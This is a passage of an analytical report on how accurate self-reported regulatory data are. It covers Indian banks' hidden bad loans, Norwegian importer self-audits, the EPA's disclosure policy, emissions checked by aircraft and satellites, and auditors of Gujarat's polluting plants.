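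Flanagan and Purnanandam (2019), in *Why Do Banks Hide Losses?*, collected the disclosures for the financial years ending in March 2016 and March 2017. Their 37 banks made up nearly the whole sector, and 32 of them exceeded a threshold at least once. The banks that disclosed a gap had left out 23% of their bad loans on average. Across the sector, the unreported bad loans came to $20 billion, and the extra provisions would have cut the banks' reported profit of $9.2 billion by 58%. Investors had not fully expected this, as the share prices of banks with a gap fell by 6% relative to the market around the first disclosures, while those of other banks rose by 1%.

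In the studies of banks' risk models, the banks with the least capital gave the most optimistic estimates, but Flanagan and Purnanandam found no meaningful link between capital and hidden bad loans in India. Banks there hid more when their chief executives were highly paid and when foreign institutions owned more of their shares. Their explanation is that distant investors rely on published figures to judge managers, so managers benefit more from a flattering figure and are less likely to be challenged on it. With only 73 yearly observations, the evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the fact that a bank's managers, rather than the bank itself, decide what to report.

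### Yes Bank

The best-known case under the rule is Yes Bank, a private lender run by its founder, Rana Kapoor. The amounts below are its bad loans before provisions, in crores of rupees.

| Financial year | Reported by the bank | Found by the RBI | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 749 | 4,926 | 15% |
| 2016–17 | 2,018 | 8,374 | 24% |
| 2017–18 | – | No divergence | 100% |
| 2018–19 | 7,882 | 11,159 | 71% |

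The bank's first explanation was that it had since dealt with most of the loans. It said repayments and other improvements had reduced the amount to about 1,040 crore by March 2017, according to BloombergQuint's *Yes Bank Reported Only A Sixth Of The Bad Loans RBI*.

When the RBI found an even larger gap the next year, Kapoor blamed the timing. He said the RBI had told the bank about the first gap only in March 2017, so there was "not enough curing time" before the next review. That might explain why the loans were still in trouble, but not why the bank reported them as performing. The financial year ended on 31 March, so the bank must have completed its accounts after learning how the RBI had classed its loans the year before.

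The loans' later history is better evidence in the bank's favour. BloombergQuint's *Bad Loans At Yes Bank Double As Regulator Detects Under-Reporting* reports that, by the end of September 2017, the bank had upgraded 47% of the disputed amount to performing and borrowers had repaid another 27%. The RBI may therefore have judged some of these loans too harshly. But the decision to upgrade a loan is partly the bank's own judgement, and a borrower can repay one loan with money from another.

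The RBI fined Yes Bank ₹6 crore for misclassifying loans and reporting a security incident late, a trivial sum for a bank that earned ₹1,000 crore in that quarter. The RBI also refused Kapoor another term, a more serious consequence that BloombergQuint's *RBI Found No Divergence In Provisioning, Asset Classification, Says Yes Bank* links to the bad-loan figures.

The bank quickly announced its clean result for 2017–18, and the RBI rebuked it for leaving out other problems found in the same inspection. The next year it again understated its bad loans, this time by ₹3,277 crore. According to BloombergQuint's *Yes Bank Discloses Bad Loan Divergence For FY19*, the bank said it had reclassified ₹1,259 crore of these since the end of the year and had identified about half of the rest as stressed.

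### Whether publication improved later reports

Flanagan and Purnanandam report that gaps across the sector fell significantly in 2017–18 and 2018–19. Firstpost's *NPA divergence of Rs 29000 cr in 12 banks* lists the twelve banks that had disclosed a gap for 2018–19 by December 2019. The average gap was about 7% of a bank's reported bad loans, or 3% without Yes Bank, compared with the earlier average of 23%. The twelve banks' gaps totalled roughly $4 billion, compared with $10 billion a year across the sector in the first two years.

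The later list may be incomplete, because the RBI sends its findings to banks at different times. The RBI's *Disclosure in the "Notes to Accounts" to the Financial Statements* (2019) had also replaced the rule's profit test with one based on profit before provisions, because the old test forced banks with little or no profit to publish trivial gaps. The change is unlikely to explain the improvement, since leaving out small gaps would raise the average gap.

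Showing that publication caused the improvement is much harder. Bad loans reported by 42 listed banks doubled from 3.4 trillion to 7 trillion rupees between September 2015 and December 2016. The recount and the RBI's orders to reclassify loans had therefore corrected much of the underreporting before any bank had to publish a gap. Each correction also left fewer old bad loans to find. Banks may have acted early because the RBI had announced in September 2015 that it would require publication, but the rule applied to all of them at once, so there is no comparison group.

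Some disagreement would remain even if every bank were honest. In BloombergQuint's *Four Years In, Some Banks Continue To Under-Report Bad Loans*, an economist at a brokerage argues that banks and the RBI will always judge some provisions differently, and that investors should worry only about large gaps in bad loans. Regulators have still tightened the disclosure rule. Since November 2019, listed banks must disclose a gap within 24 hours of hearing from the RBI. *Reserve Bank of India (Financial Statements – Presentation and Disclosures) Directions* (2022) lowered the bad-loan threshold for disclosure from 15% to 10%, and then to 5% for years ending in March 2024 or later.

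### Loans that the recount missed

All these gaps are accurate only if the RBI's figure is correct. The chapter *Regulatory Forbearance* (2021) in India's 2020–21 Economic Survey, a yearly government report, argues that the review greatly underestimated bad loans because inspectors concentrated on restructured ones, which banks had to disclose anyway. A bank could hide a bad loan better by lending the borrower new money to repay it, a practice known as evergreening.

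Suppose a company owes a bank 100 crore and cannot pay 10 crore of interest. The bank lends 10 crore to a related company, which passes the money to the first company so it can pay the interest on time. The original loan still looks sound, although the group now owes 110 crore. An inspector would have to trace the money through both companies to discover this.

The Economic Survey compared each bank's gap with its earlier lending to companies whose profits did not cover their interest. If inspectors had caught most evergreening, banks that did more of this lending should have had larger gaps. The correlation was close to zero, compared with 0.45 for restructured loans. At Yes Bank the gap was about 5% of all loans, while the two indicators of evergreening were 38% and 52%. The bank's reported bad loans rose from 0.75% of its lending in 2015–16 to 16.8% in 2019–20, and the RBI had to rescue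 it.

The indicators are crude, since a bank may have good reason to lend to a company having a bad year. Some of Yes Bank's loans may also have gone bad only after the inspections. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the RBI published little about its method. But if the criticism is even partly right, Indian banks' reports were less accurate than the published gaps suggest, and a finding of no divergence could mean the bank and the RBI had missed the same loans.

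The recount may also have given banks new reasons to hide losses. The Economic Survey criticises the RBI for neither making banks raise capital afterwards nor arranging for anyone to provide it, so banks that had just admitted large losses were poorly placed to admit more. Borrowers seem to have changed their behaviour too. *The Effect of Bank Capital Constraints on Borrower Accounting Practices* (Nahar, Chauhan and Ghosh, 2025) finds that companies that borrowed from the affected banks kept less cautious accounts after the review. Inspectors use borrowers' finances to judge whether a loan is sound, so such accounts would make the next recount harder.

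## Firms' reports of their own environmental violations

The European and Indian bank supervisors focused on loans they already doubted. In an experiment that Telle helped set up, Norway's environmental agency instead chose at random which firms would assess themselves and which an official would visit.

### The Norwegian experiment

The firms imported manufactured goods from Asia, such as toys, electronics and construction products, which can contain heavy metals and other hazardous substances. The agency had barely enforced the rules on these goods before 2007, so it had little idea which importers were breaking them. It grouped about 2,000 importers from customs records by type of business, size and potential harm, then drew firms at random from each group, taking more from the groups that could do the most damage.

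Both kinds of audit used the same eight-page form, or thereabouts, which covered the firm's knowledge of the rules, the hazardous substances in its products and its handling of waste. In a self-audit, the firm filled in the form and posted it back. In an on-site audit, an official filled it in during a visit. Someone at the agency then read each form and decided whether it showed a violation.

| | On-site audits | Self-audits |
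|---|---|---|
| Number, 2008–2010 | 114 | 420 |
| Share with at least one violation | 54% | 30% |

Firms were assigned to the two types of audit at random, so the gap of 24 percentage points measures how much less the self-audits revealed, with a margin of error of about ten points. The gap grows to 28 points when Telle adjusts for the year and the group each firm came from.

If the officials found every violator, self-audits exposed about 56% of them (30 in 54). Officials presumably missed some, so the true share is probably lower. Officials would also have found violations at roughly a third or more of the firms with clean self-audits. Out of 100 importers, 70 would return a form showing no violation, but officials would find violations at 54. Even if those 54 include all 30 firms whose forms showed a violation, the other 24 must be among the 70 with clean forms.

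This form gave firms less room to judge themselves favourably than US companies have in their control reports. Importers answered the questions, and the agency decided whether the answers showed a violation. A firm could therefore reveal a violation by answering honestly, even if it had never heard of the rule. If importers had only had to state whether they complied, the gap might well have been wider.

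The agency did not record how serious each violation was, so the experiment can't show whether the self-audits missed mostly trivial violations or mostly serious ones.

### Ignorance and evasion among the importers

Telle concedes that some of the gap may be due to ignorance rather than evasion. An importer of plastic toys may not know what is in the plastic, and someone filling in a form may not think to find out. A visiting official can ask for the supplier's documents or notice a drum of waste that the firm had forgotten.

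In another part of the experiment, the agency sent a letter to randomly chosen importers before the audits began. The letter summarised the most relevant rules, announced that the agency would audit more firms and warned that it might report serious violations to the police. The summary should have reduced violations if firms were breaking the rules mainly because they didn't know them, and the threat of more audits should have reduced them if firms were taking a calculated risk.

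Neither seems to have happened. Audits found violations at 41% of the firms that had received the letter and 33% of those that had not. The difference is not statistically significant, and adjusting for year and group reduces it to two percentage points. With 327 audits, the experiment could have missed a reduction in violations of as much as ten percentage points. Some firms also may not have read the letter.

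Telle suspects that the agency's habit of issuing warnings explains the result. When the agency finds a violation, it normally sends the firm a letter with a deadline and punishes the firm only if it fails to respond. A firm that expects a second chance has little reason to learn the rules or to comply before it is caught. Its ignorance may be genuine, but the firm also benefits from it, as did the firms in Pfaff and Sanchirico's model that chose not to investigate.

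Actual audits did seem to change behaviour. The following year, the agency drew many of the same firms again and compared them with firms that had not been audited the year before. Of those unaudited firms, 41% had a violation. The rate was 28 percentage points lower among firms that had received an on-site audit and 12 points lower among those that had audited themselves. Self-assessment therefore appears to have done some good beyond exposing violations, as it did when small US companies first had to assess their financial controls.

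An official's visit may work better because the official explains the rules. A visit also uncovers more violations, so more firms receive a warning and a demand to fix something, and Telle cannot separate the two effects. I would also treat the measure with caution, because most of the follow-up audits were self-audits and some firms could have learned from the first round which answers caused trouble.

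Telle found almost the same average effect after adjusting for the type of follow-up audit, but that adjustment would not show whether some firms had become better at filling in the form.

On-site audits cost much more than self-audits, so Telle suggests a compromise in which a consultant or accountant must approve the firm's answers. However, an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays may be reluctant to contradict it.

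### The American discount for disclosure

The Norwegian importers had to return the form. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also invites firms to look for violations and report them voluntarily. Its *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995), usually called the Audit Policy, offers lower penalties to firms that do. According to the law firm Goldberg Segalla, roughly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020.

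An EPA penalty has two parts. One recovers the money the firm saved by breaking the rule, and the other punishes the firm according to how serious the violation was. The EPA says a firm that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays none of the punitive part, though the agency can still collect the savings. If the firm meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic search, the EPA cuts the punitive part by 75%. The EPA also will not recommend criminal prosecution if the firm meets the relevant conditions, and it does not routinely ask for firms' audit reports.

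The firm must disclose the violation within 21 days of discovering it, and before a regulator would probably have found it anyway. It must usually correct the violation within 60 days of discovery. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and any the firm found through monitoring that the law already required. A factory therefore can't earn the discount by reporting what its compulsory emissions monitor recorded.

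Suppose a violation saved the firm $B$, the punitive part of the penalty is $G$, and the EPA has a chance $p$ of finding the violation if the firm keeps quiet. With the full discount, disclosure costs $B$, while silence costs $p(B+G)$ on average. Disclosure is therefore cheaper when

$$\frac{B}{G} < \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the chance of detection is 20%, a plant gains by disclosing only if the violation saved it less than a quarter of the punitive penalty. A plant that forgot to file a form might have saved $1,000 and face a punitive penalty of $14,000. It would pay $1,000 if it disclosed and an average of $3,000 if it kept quiet. A plant that never installed a required filter might have saved $400,000 and face a punitive penalty of $200,000. It would pay $400,000 if it disclosed and an average of $120,000 if it kept quiet. If disclosure earned only the 75% discount on the punitive penalty,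 rather than a full waiver, neither plant would gain by disclosing at this detection rate.

On these assumptions, the policy should attract mostly minor violations, and it does. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined the cases filed under the policy from 1994 to 1999. According to Stafford's *Should You Turn Yourself In* (2007), it found that over 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. The violations that regulators detected themselves were very different.

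Pfaff and Sanchirico gave the policy's incentives as one possible explanation. Another was the cost of auditing, since a missing form is much easier to find than a leak. They also suggested that some firms might disclose minor violations as "red herrings" to distract regulators from worse ones. The exclusions probably contribute too, because they rule out some of the most serious violations regardless of what a firm would choose to disclose.

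Later disclosures followed a similar pattern. The Society of Environmental Journalists reported that in 2008 the EPA said many had concerned minor paperwork problems, although a few serious cases had led to multimillion-dollar fines. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) reports about 545 disclosures a year through the agency's online portal, more than half under a law on emergency planning and the public's right to know about chemicals. Paperwork violations can be harmful, since neighbours may rely on a missing form to learn what a plant releases. But thousands of such disclosures are weak evidence that firms also report their serious violations.

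Leniency can also weaken the reason to comply. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) show that when deterrence is weak and misconduct is profitable, penalty discounts for self-reporting can increase social harm by making misconduct even more profitable. Under the Audit Policy, if the EPA collects the savings, the plant without a filter gains nothing by breaking the rule and then confessing. Otherwise, the plant could keep $400,000 at least once before the exclusion for repeat violations applied.

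### Whether inspections prompt firms to disclose

In Kaplow and Shavell's theory, firms confess because they might otherwise get caught, so more inspections should produce more disclosures. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found this pattern under the Audit Policy in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (2007). Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. Stafford likewise found more disclosure among hazardous waste facilities that regulators inspected often.

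Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, found no such effect. The study compared all 551 companies that used the policy in the two years to September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that the EPA had caught breaking environmental law in the same period. The disclosing companies had averaged 0.89 inspections per facility over the previous two years, compared with 0.37 for the others. But the disclosers were also larger, and 58% of them had broken the right-to-know law, compared with 8% of the companies that the EPA caught. Once the study adjusted for such differences, inspections no longer predicted which companies disclosed.

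Different comparison groups may explain much of the disagreement. Short and Toffel studied which regulated facilities went on to disclose violations, whereas Stretesky studied companies whose violations had already come to light and asked whether they had disclosed them or been caught. Inspections can increase both disclosure and the chance of being caught, as in this invented example.

| | Rarely inspected | Often inspected |
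|---|---|---|
| Companies with a violation | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Disclose it | 10 | 30 |
| Get caught | 20 | 60 |
| Share of all violators that disclose | 1% | 3% |
| Share of known violators that disclosed | 33% | 33% |

Frequent inspection triples the number of disclosures here, but a study limited to known violators would find no effect. Stretesky's result could therefore arise even if inspections do prompt disclosure. It better supports the narrower conclusion that, among known violations, company size and the type of violation best predict whether the company reported the violation.

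The comparison group may not be the whole explanation. Stretesky and Gabriel (2005) also compared disclosers with companies that regulators had caught, but looked only at violations of the Clean Air Act. According to Toffel and Short, that study found more disclosure in industries and regions with many inspections. None of these studies assigned inspections at random, and regulators may inspect a facility more often for reasons that also make it more likely to disclose.

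Letters from the EPA may have worked better than the Norwegian one. In Stretesky's final report to the agency, *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws*, companies in industries that had received letters about the policy had more than three times the odds of disclosing. The effect was no longer clear when Stretesky compared companies within the same industry, but the EPA chose recipients largely by industry, which left little variation within industries to compare. The EPA's letters also offered firms something in return. One told small steel mills that they could report violations under the policy before inspections increased, while the Norwegian importers received only a warning.

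### What firms do after disclosing

A disclosure would be more valuable if it showed that a firm had begun to police itself properly. Toffel and Short (2008) tested this in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* by counting accidental and other one-off releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank. They matched each disclosing facility with others in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The full matched sample contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed violations.

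| Change after disclosure, relative to similar facilities | Clean record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| One-off toxic releases | 23% fewer | No significant change |
| Inspections | 23% fewer | No significant change |

Facilities counted as having a clean record if regulators had cited no violations and taken no enforcement action in the year of disclosure or the two years before it. Releases from these facilities fell after they disclosed, while the estimated fall at facilities with poor records was only 7% and could easily have been due to chance. The evidence that the two groups differed is weaker than the table might suggest, because a difference this large would arise about 6% of the time if the groups did not differ. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that disclosing firms improved on average.

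The facilities also reported these releases themselves, to a public inventory of toxic chemicals. A fall in reported releases could mean fewer accidents or less complete reporting, and regulators were inspecting the clean-record facilities less often. If disclosure made firms more candid, they would also report accidents they had previously left out, and the data would understate any fall in accidents. Matching also can't account for motives. A manager who had already decided to improve the plant might both disclose an old violation and repair the tanks.

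Regulators disagreed about what a disclosed violation implied. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that a disclosure would make a firm seem less suspicious, while another thought that a facility with one mistake probably had others. On average, inspectors seem to have rewarded the firms that improved and kept watching the rest, as the agency would want.

Stafford's findings on hazardous waste are less reassuring. Facilities that disclosed violations were also less likely to be inspected afterwards, but the reduction was larger for those with poor records. A facility on the regulator's watch list faces more inspections, so it could gain a good deal by admitting a minor violation. Stafford concludes that facilities may be able to disclose strategically to reduce future enforcement, much as Pfaff and Sanchirico had suspected. The two studies cover different laws and use different methods,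 so both patterns could be real.

### Recent changes in emphasis

In 2008 the EPA announced new incentives under the policy for firms to audit facilities they had recently bought, where they can blame violations on the previous owner. Since 2015, firms have made most disclosures through an online portal that, according to the EPA, processes them automatically. This saves time, but officials may give routine disclosures less individual attention.

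In 2025 the agency moved further towards cooperation. D'Angelo and Green (2025), in *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*, describe it as relying more on voluntary disclosure and help with compliance, and less on adversarial enforcement. They advise companies to treat this as an opportunity. But if firms disclose mainly because they fear detection, weaker enforcement would undermine the policy. In the earlier calculation, if the chance of detection falls from 20% to 10%, disclosure pays only when the savings are below a ninth of the punitive penalty, instead of a quarter. Firms would have even less reason to report the violations that had saved them the most money.

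## Reported emissions compared with independent measurements

Factories usually calculate the air pollution they report instead of measuring it. Researchers can now check many of these figures with aircraft, satellites and air monitors that the factories don't control, and they have found some very large gaps between reported and measured emissions.

Reported emissions can differ from independent measurements because the factory used a poor method or polluted less while someone was measuring, or because somebody falsified the data. An outside measurement, like an inspection, often can't show which of these happened.

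### How plants calculate their emissions

A plant usually multiplies its activity, such as the tonnes of coal it burned, by an emission factor, which is the average pollution per tonne that testers found at similar plants. If $A$ is the activity, $f$ is the factor and $e$ is the share of the pollution that a filter removes, the plant reports

$$A \times f \times (1-e).$$

Suppose a plant burns 20,000 tonnes of coal a year, the emission factor is 5 kg per tonne and the filter removes 95% of the pollution. The plant reports 5 tonnes of pollution. If the filter fails for a month and nobody notices, the plant emits almost 13 tonnes, but the calculation still gives 5 because it assumes that the filter works.

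The EPA publishes more than 21,500 emission factors in its AP-42 handbook. In an enforcement alert, EPA (2020) acknowledged that it rates half of them "below average" or "poor" and has not rated another fifth. Testers generally avoided unusual operating conditions, so the factors leave out short surges in emissions, such as those from a faulty filter. In the handbook's updated introduction, EPA (2024) advises against using the factors to judge whether a particular plant complies with its limits, because the factors are averages and about half of all plants emit more.

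Emission factors are more suitable for estimating a region's total emissions than a single plant's, because errors at individual plants can cancel out in the total. Plants use them anyway because they are cheap. The EPA estimates that a continuous chimney monitor costs $20,000 to $50,000 a year, and that a test lasting a few hours costs about $20,000.

A company can follow the handbook and still get its emissions badly wrong. Companies estimated the fumes from heated tanks of heavy fuel oil using the handbook's standard value for how readily the oil evaporates. Testers measured some tanks in 2012 and 2013 and found that this value had made the estimates 100 times too low. Sprague Resources, which had such tanks at seven sites in New England, later paid $350,000 in penalties because some sites lacked required permits and other permits did not fully account for the fumes.

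Some of these errors benefit the company that makes them. A wood-products company used an emission factor that the EPA had rated "poor" and concluded that its plants did not need permits. It later paid a $1.1 million penalty and had to install equipment costing $70 million. A company can pick a favourable factor without inventing any data, just as the banks chose methods that gave low estimates of trading risk.

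### Methane leaks measured from the air

Methane, the main component of natural gas, is a powerful greenhouse gas. The US government estimates leaks from the oil and gas industry largely by counting equipment and multiplying by emission factors. Researchers can check these estimates from aircraft because methane absorbs infrared light. They measure the plume above a site and use the wind speed to calculate how fast the gas is escaping.

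*US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) combined 15 aerial surveys of six regions that produced about half of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas. It estimated that 2.95% of the gas was escaping, roughly three times the government's figure. Regional rates ranged from 0.75% to 9.63%.

In 11 of the 15 surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites produced at least half of all well-site emissions. This concentration makes it hard to obtain a reliable emission factor. If 1% of sites cause half the emissions and testers visit 50 sites at random, they have a 61% chance of missing all of the worst sites. Their emission factor would then be about half the true average.

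The aerial estimate has weaknesses too. If researchers overestimate the wind speed by 20%, they overestimate the leak by about 20%. Aircraft also miss small leaks, so Sherwin and colleagues used simulations to estimate their contribution. The error range is narrow, at 2.8% to 3.1%, but a bias shared by all the surveys could put the true rate outside it.

Other measurements also exceed official estimates. In *New data show US oil gas methane emissions over four times higher*, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which campaigns for tighter methane rules, compares its own measurements with the EPA's estimates. Loss rates ranged from less than 1% to nearly 8% of gas production across regions. EDF had to subtract methane from coal mines and other sources, which adds uncertainty, but only a very large error in that subtraction could explain a fourfold gap.

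These surveys are evidence against the government's method, but they don't show that any particular company lied. A company could count its equipment correctly, apply the official emission factors and still not know that one of its tanks had a hatch stuck open.

### Organic gases from the Canadian oil sands

Canada's oil sands contain bitumen, a petroleum so thick that companies dig it up or extract it from deeper underground, often with steam. *Total organic carbon measurements reveal major gaps in petrochemical emissions reporting* (He, Ditto and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of organic gases other than methane at 12 of these operations. These gases can harm health directly or react in the air to form smog and fine particles.

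The researchers made 30 flights between April and July 2018. Their aircraft carried two carbon dioxide analysers, one behind a catalyst that turned every organic gas into carbon dioxide. The difference between the two readings gave the total organic carbon, including compounds that nobody had thought to measure. Flying around a site let the researchers compare the air entering and leaving it and calculate its hourly emissions.

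At the three sites with the highest emissions, the estimates were 20 to 64 times what the companies had reported. The 12 operations together emitted about 1.6 million tonnes of carbon a year, slightly more than Canada's official total for such gases from all human sources.

Most of the missing carbon was in heavier compounds, which evaporate less easily than those companies usually measure. Mongabay's *Canada oil sands air pollution 20-64 times worse than industry says* (2024) describes the companies' methods as inaccurate but possibly legal. However, according to He and colleagues, oil sands operators must also report the heavier compounds, and only a few did so in 2018. By 2021 companies were reporting more of them, but still only about 1% of the total the researchers had measured.

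The heavier compounds explain only part of the gap. They made up about 60% of the carbon in the most concentrated plumes. If the same share applied at the three largest sites, emissions of the other compounds alone would still be roughly 8 to 26 times the reported totals.

Companies may not have known about some of the sources. In laboratory tests, wet mining waste released little gas at first, but once dry, it released the heavier compounds for weeks. Companies dry this waste to shrink their waste ponds, and nobody had treated the dried waste as a source of these emissions.

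The yearly estimates are less certain than the hourly ones. The researchers measured the ratio of organic carbon to nitrogen oxides at each site, then multiplied it by the nitrogen oxides the company had reported for the year. The check therefore depends partly on another self-reported figure. If a company had understated its nitrogen oxides, the estimate of its organic carbon would also be too low.

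Scaling up the hourly measurements directly gave results that differed by a factor of 2.2 on average and 3 at most. All the flights took place in spring and summer, when warmth may increase evaporation. But even if the estimates were three times too high, the sites would still have emitted at least six times what the companies reported.

### Toxic releases and the first-digit test

US factories also report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory. In August 2025 the EPA presented a 21% fall in reported releases between 2014 and 2023 as proof that industry was improving. Less complete reporting could explain part of that fall, as it could for the accidental releases that Toffel and Short counted.

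Reported air emissions fell by 48% in the 1990s. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) tested whether the air had improved by as much. According to *Validity and Self-Reported Data* (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, 2023), the study compared reports on 12 chemicals from factories within 50 km of an EPA monitoring station with readings from more than 5,000 stations. The monitors did not always show reductions as large as the factories had reported.

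This comparison can't identify which factories misreported. A monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and from businesses too small to report, so a factory could halve its emissions without changing the reading much.

De Marchi and Hamilton therefore also examined the reported numbers themselves. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Under this pattern, known as Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit $d$ is

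$$\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{d}\right).$$

Where the monitor readings followed Benford's law, with fewer numbers beginning with each higher digit, the factories' reports should have followed it too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that factories were not estimating these emissions accurately. Somebody who guesses may write down 500 pounds much more often than the law predicts. But the test cannot show whether the guesses were too high or too low, or whether anyone meant to deceive.

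Very inaccurate figures can also pass the test. If every factory used an emission factor 100 times too small, each number would keep its first digit, so the pattern would not change. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that the inventory as a whole follows Benford's law.

Factories faced little risk of being caught misreporting. Long and colleagues note that fewer than 2% of the EPA's environmental compliance cases in the year de Marchi and Hamilton examined involved these reports, and those cases often concerned factories that had not filed one. Tighter oversight may make the reports more accurate. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) used Benford's law to compare lead reports from before and after a stricter EPA rule took effect in 2001, and found a significant improvement.

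### Cleaner air on monitored days

An accurate instrument can still give a misleading average if people know when it will be running. US counties that exceed national limits on fine particles in the air face stricter rules for factories and can lose federal road funding. To save money, many monitoring sites collect a sample only every sixth day, on dates the EPA publishes in advance.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used readings from a satellite that passes over at about 10:30 every morning, including on days when the ground monitors are off. Near 1,193 monitoring sites, particle pollution between 2001 and 2013 was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

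The monitoring schedule is the likely cause of the gap, because very little else follows a six-day cycle. There was no gap around sites that sampled every day, or around sites that used the six-day schedule to measure pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 of the monitors closed, the gap around them disappeared because pollution rose on the days they would have run and changed little on the others. Somebody had apparently been cutting pollution on monitored days.

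The gap was much larger than average in the places that had the most to lose. It exceeded 7% when a county's particle pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and nearly disappeared when the air had recently been clean. If a county's true average is 15.5 and ground-level pollution is 7% higher on unmonitored days, the monitor will record an average of about 14.6 and the county will appear to comply.

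Zou doubts that factories arranged this by themselves, since they don't normally see the previous month's readings, while local governments do. Local governments can also issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The extra warnings make up about 100 of the 6,232 in the data, so they probably explain only part of the gap. Officials may also have coordinated with factories, but Zou could not observe this directly.

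Nobody had to falsify a reading. The air really was cleaner when the monitor was running, but those days did not represent the rest.

More frequent sampling seems to help. At sites that took a sample every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance. Daily sampling would remove the choice of days, but it costs about $41,000 per site each year, compared with $21,000 for sampling every sixth day. A secret random schedule might cost less than daily sampling, but the dates might not stay secret for long because staff have to visit many monitors to collect the samples.

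Local governments can also leave a monitor off when the air is polluted. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down when local authorities had forecast poor air quality. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. These clusters are evidence of a pattern, but an individual monitor may still have broken down for an innocent reason.

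### Chinese power plants and Volkswagen

A continuous monitor in a chimney measures emissions every day, but the plant may be able to interfere with it. At the end of 2013, China began requiring 14,410 firms to upload hourly readings from such monitors. In July 2014, it tightened the limits on sulphur dioxide from existing coal power plants, most sharply in its most polluted and populous regions.

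Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, checked the plants' readings against NASA satellite measurements. A satellite cannot easily separate the emissions of neighbouring plants, so for this comparison they used 35 plants that each accounted for at least half of the generating capacity within 35 km.

| | Less polluted regions | Most polluted regions |
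|---|---|---|
| Limit before July 2014 (mg per cubic metre) | 400 | 400 |
| New limit | 200 | 50 |
| Fall in the plants' own readings | 32.5 | 51 |
| Fall in the satellite readings | 20.8 | About 0 |

The falls are in log points, which are close to percentages when they are small, but a fall of 51 log points is about 40%. The satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources, so it should show a smaller fall than the plants report, even if their reports are honest. But in the most polluted regions, where plants had reported the larger reduction, the satellite showed no clear fall.

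That looks suspicious, because these plants had the strongest reason to report less pollution than they emitted, but the comparison does not prove falsification. The plants' own monitors showed them meeting the new limit only about half the time, and a plant inventing data would presumably have invented enough to comply, though some may have altered only their worst readings. Alternatively, emissions from other sources nearby may have risen, or the plants may have burned more coal, which would increase their total emissions without raising the concentration in the chimney. Karplus and colleagues call for closer scrutiny of the data.

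The evidence against Volkswagen is much stronger. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Zou compares this with the cleaner air on monitored days, because in both cases the instruments correctly measured atypical behaviour. But Volkswagen had hidden the software from regulators and certified that its cars complied.

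Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They could not determine the cause from their measurements, and Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults. It admitted installing the software in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its new models, and pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017. The EPA responded by telling carmakers that it would also test cars under other driving conditions, without revealing them in advance.

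## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: who chooses, pays and checks them

Telle's suggestion that a consultant should approve firms' self-audits would help only if the consultant were willing to contradict a paying client. Polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have needed outside audits since 1996, and originally hired their own auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether these auditors would report more pollution if somebody else chose, paid and checked them.

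### The old audits

The audits grew out of a lawsuit, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, including this experiment. In 1995, farmers sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court then ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly outside audit, in addition to inspections by the state's pollution board, which had too few staff to inspect every plant.

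An audit team visited a plant for about a day in each of three seasons. It was supposed to measure the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, then report the results to the plant and the board. But the plant chose the auditor, negotiated the price and could hire somebody else the next year. An auditor who reported a violation therefore risked losing the client, and a reputation for leniency could bring in more work. Auditors of company accounts also risk losing clients this way.

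The rules included several safeguards. Each audit team needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. If an auditor filed an inaccurate report, the board could withdraw its certificate and void its reports on other plants. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

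None of these rules stopped a plant from choosing a lenient auditor. After three years it had to change auditors but could pick another lenient one. Decertification was a severe threat, but the board barely reviewed the reports, so it had little evidence to act on. In a Harvard teaching case by the HKS Case Program (2016), Hardik Shah, a senior official at the board, recalled a "gut feeling" that some auditors were holding back but "no proof".

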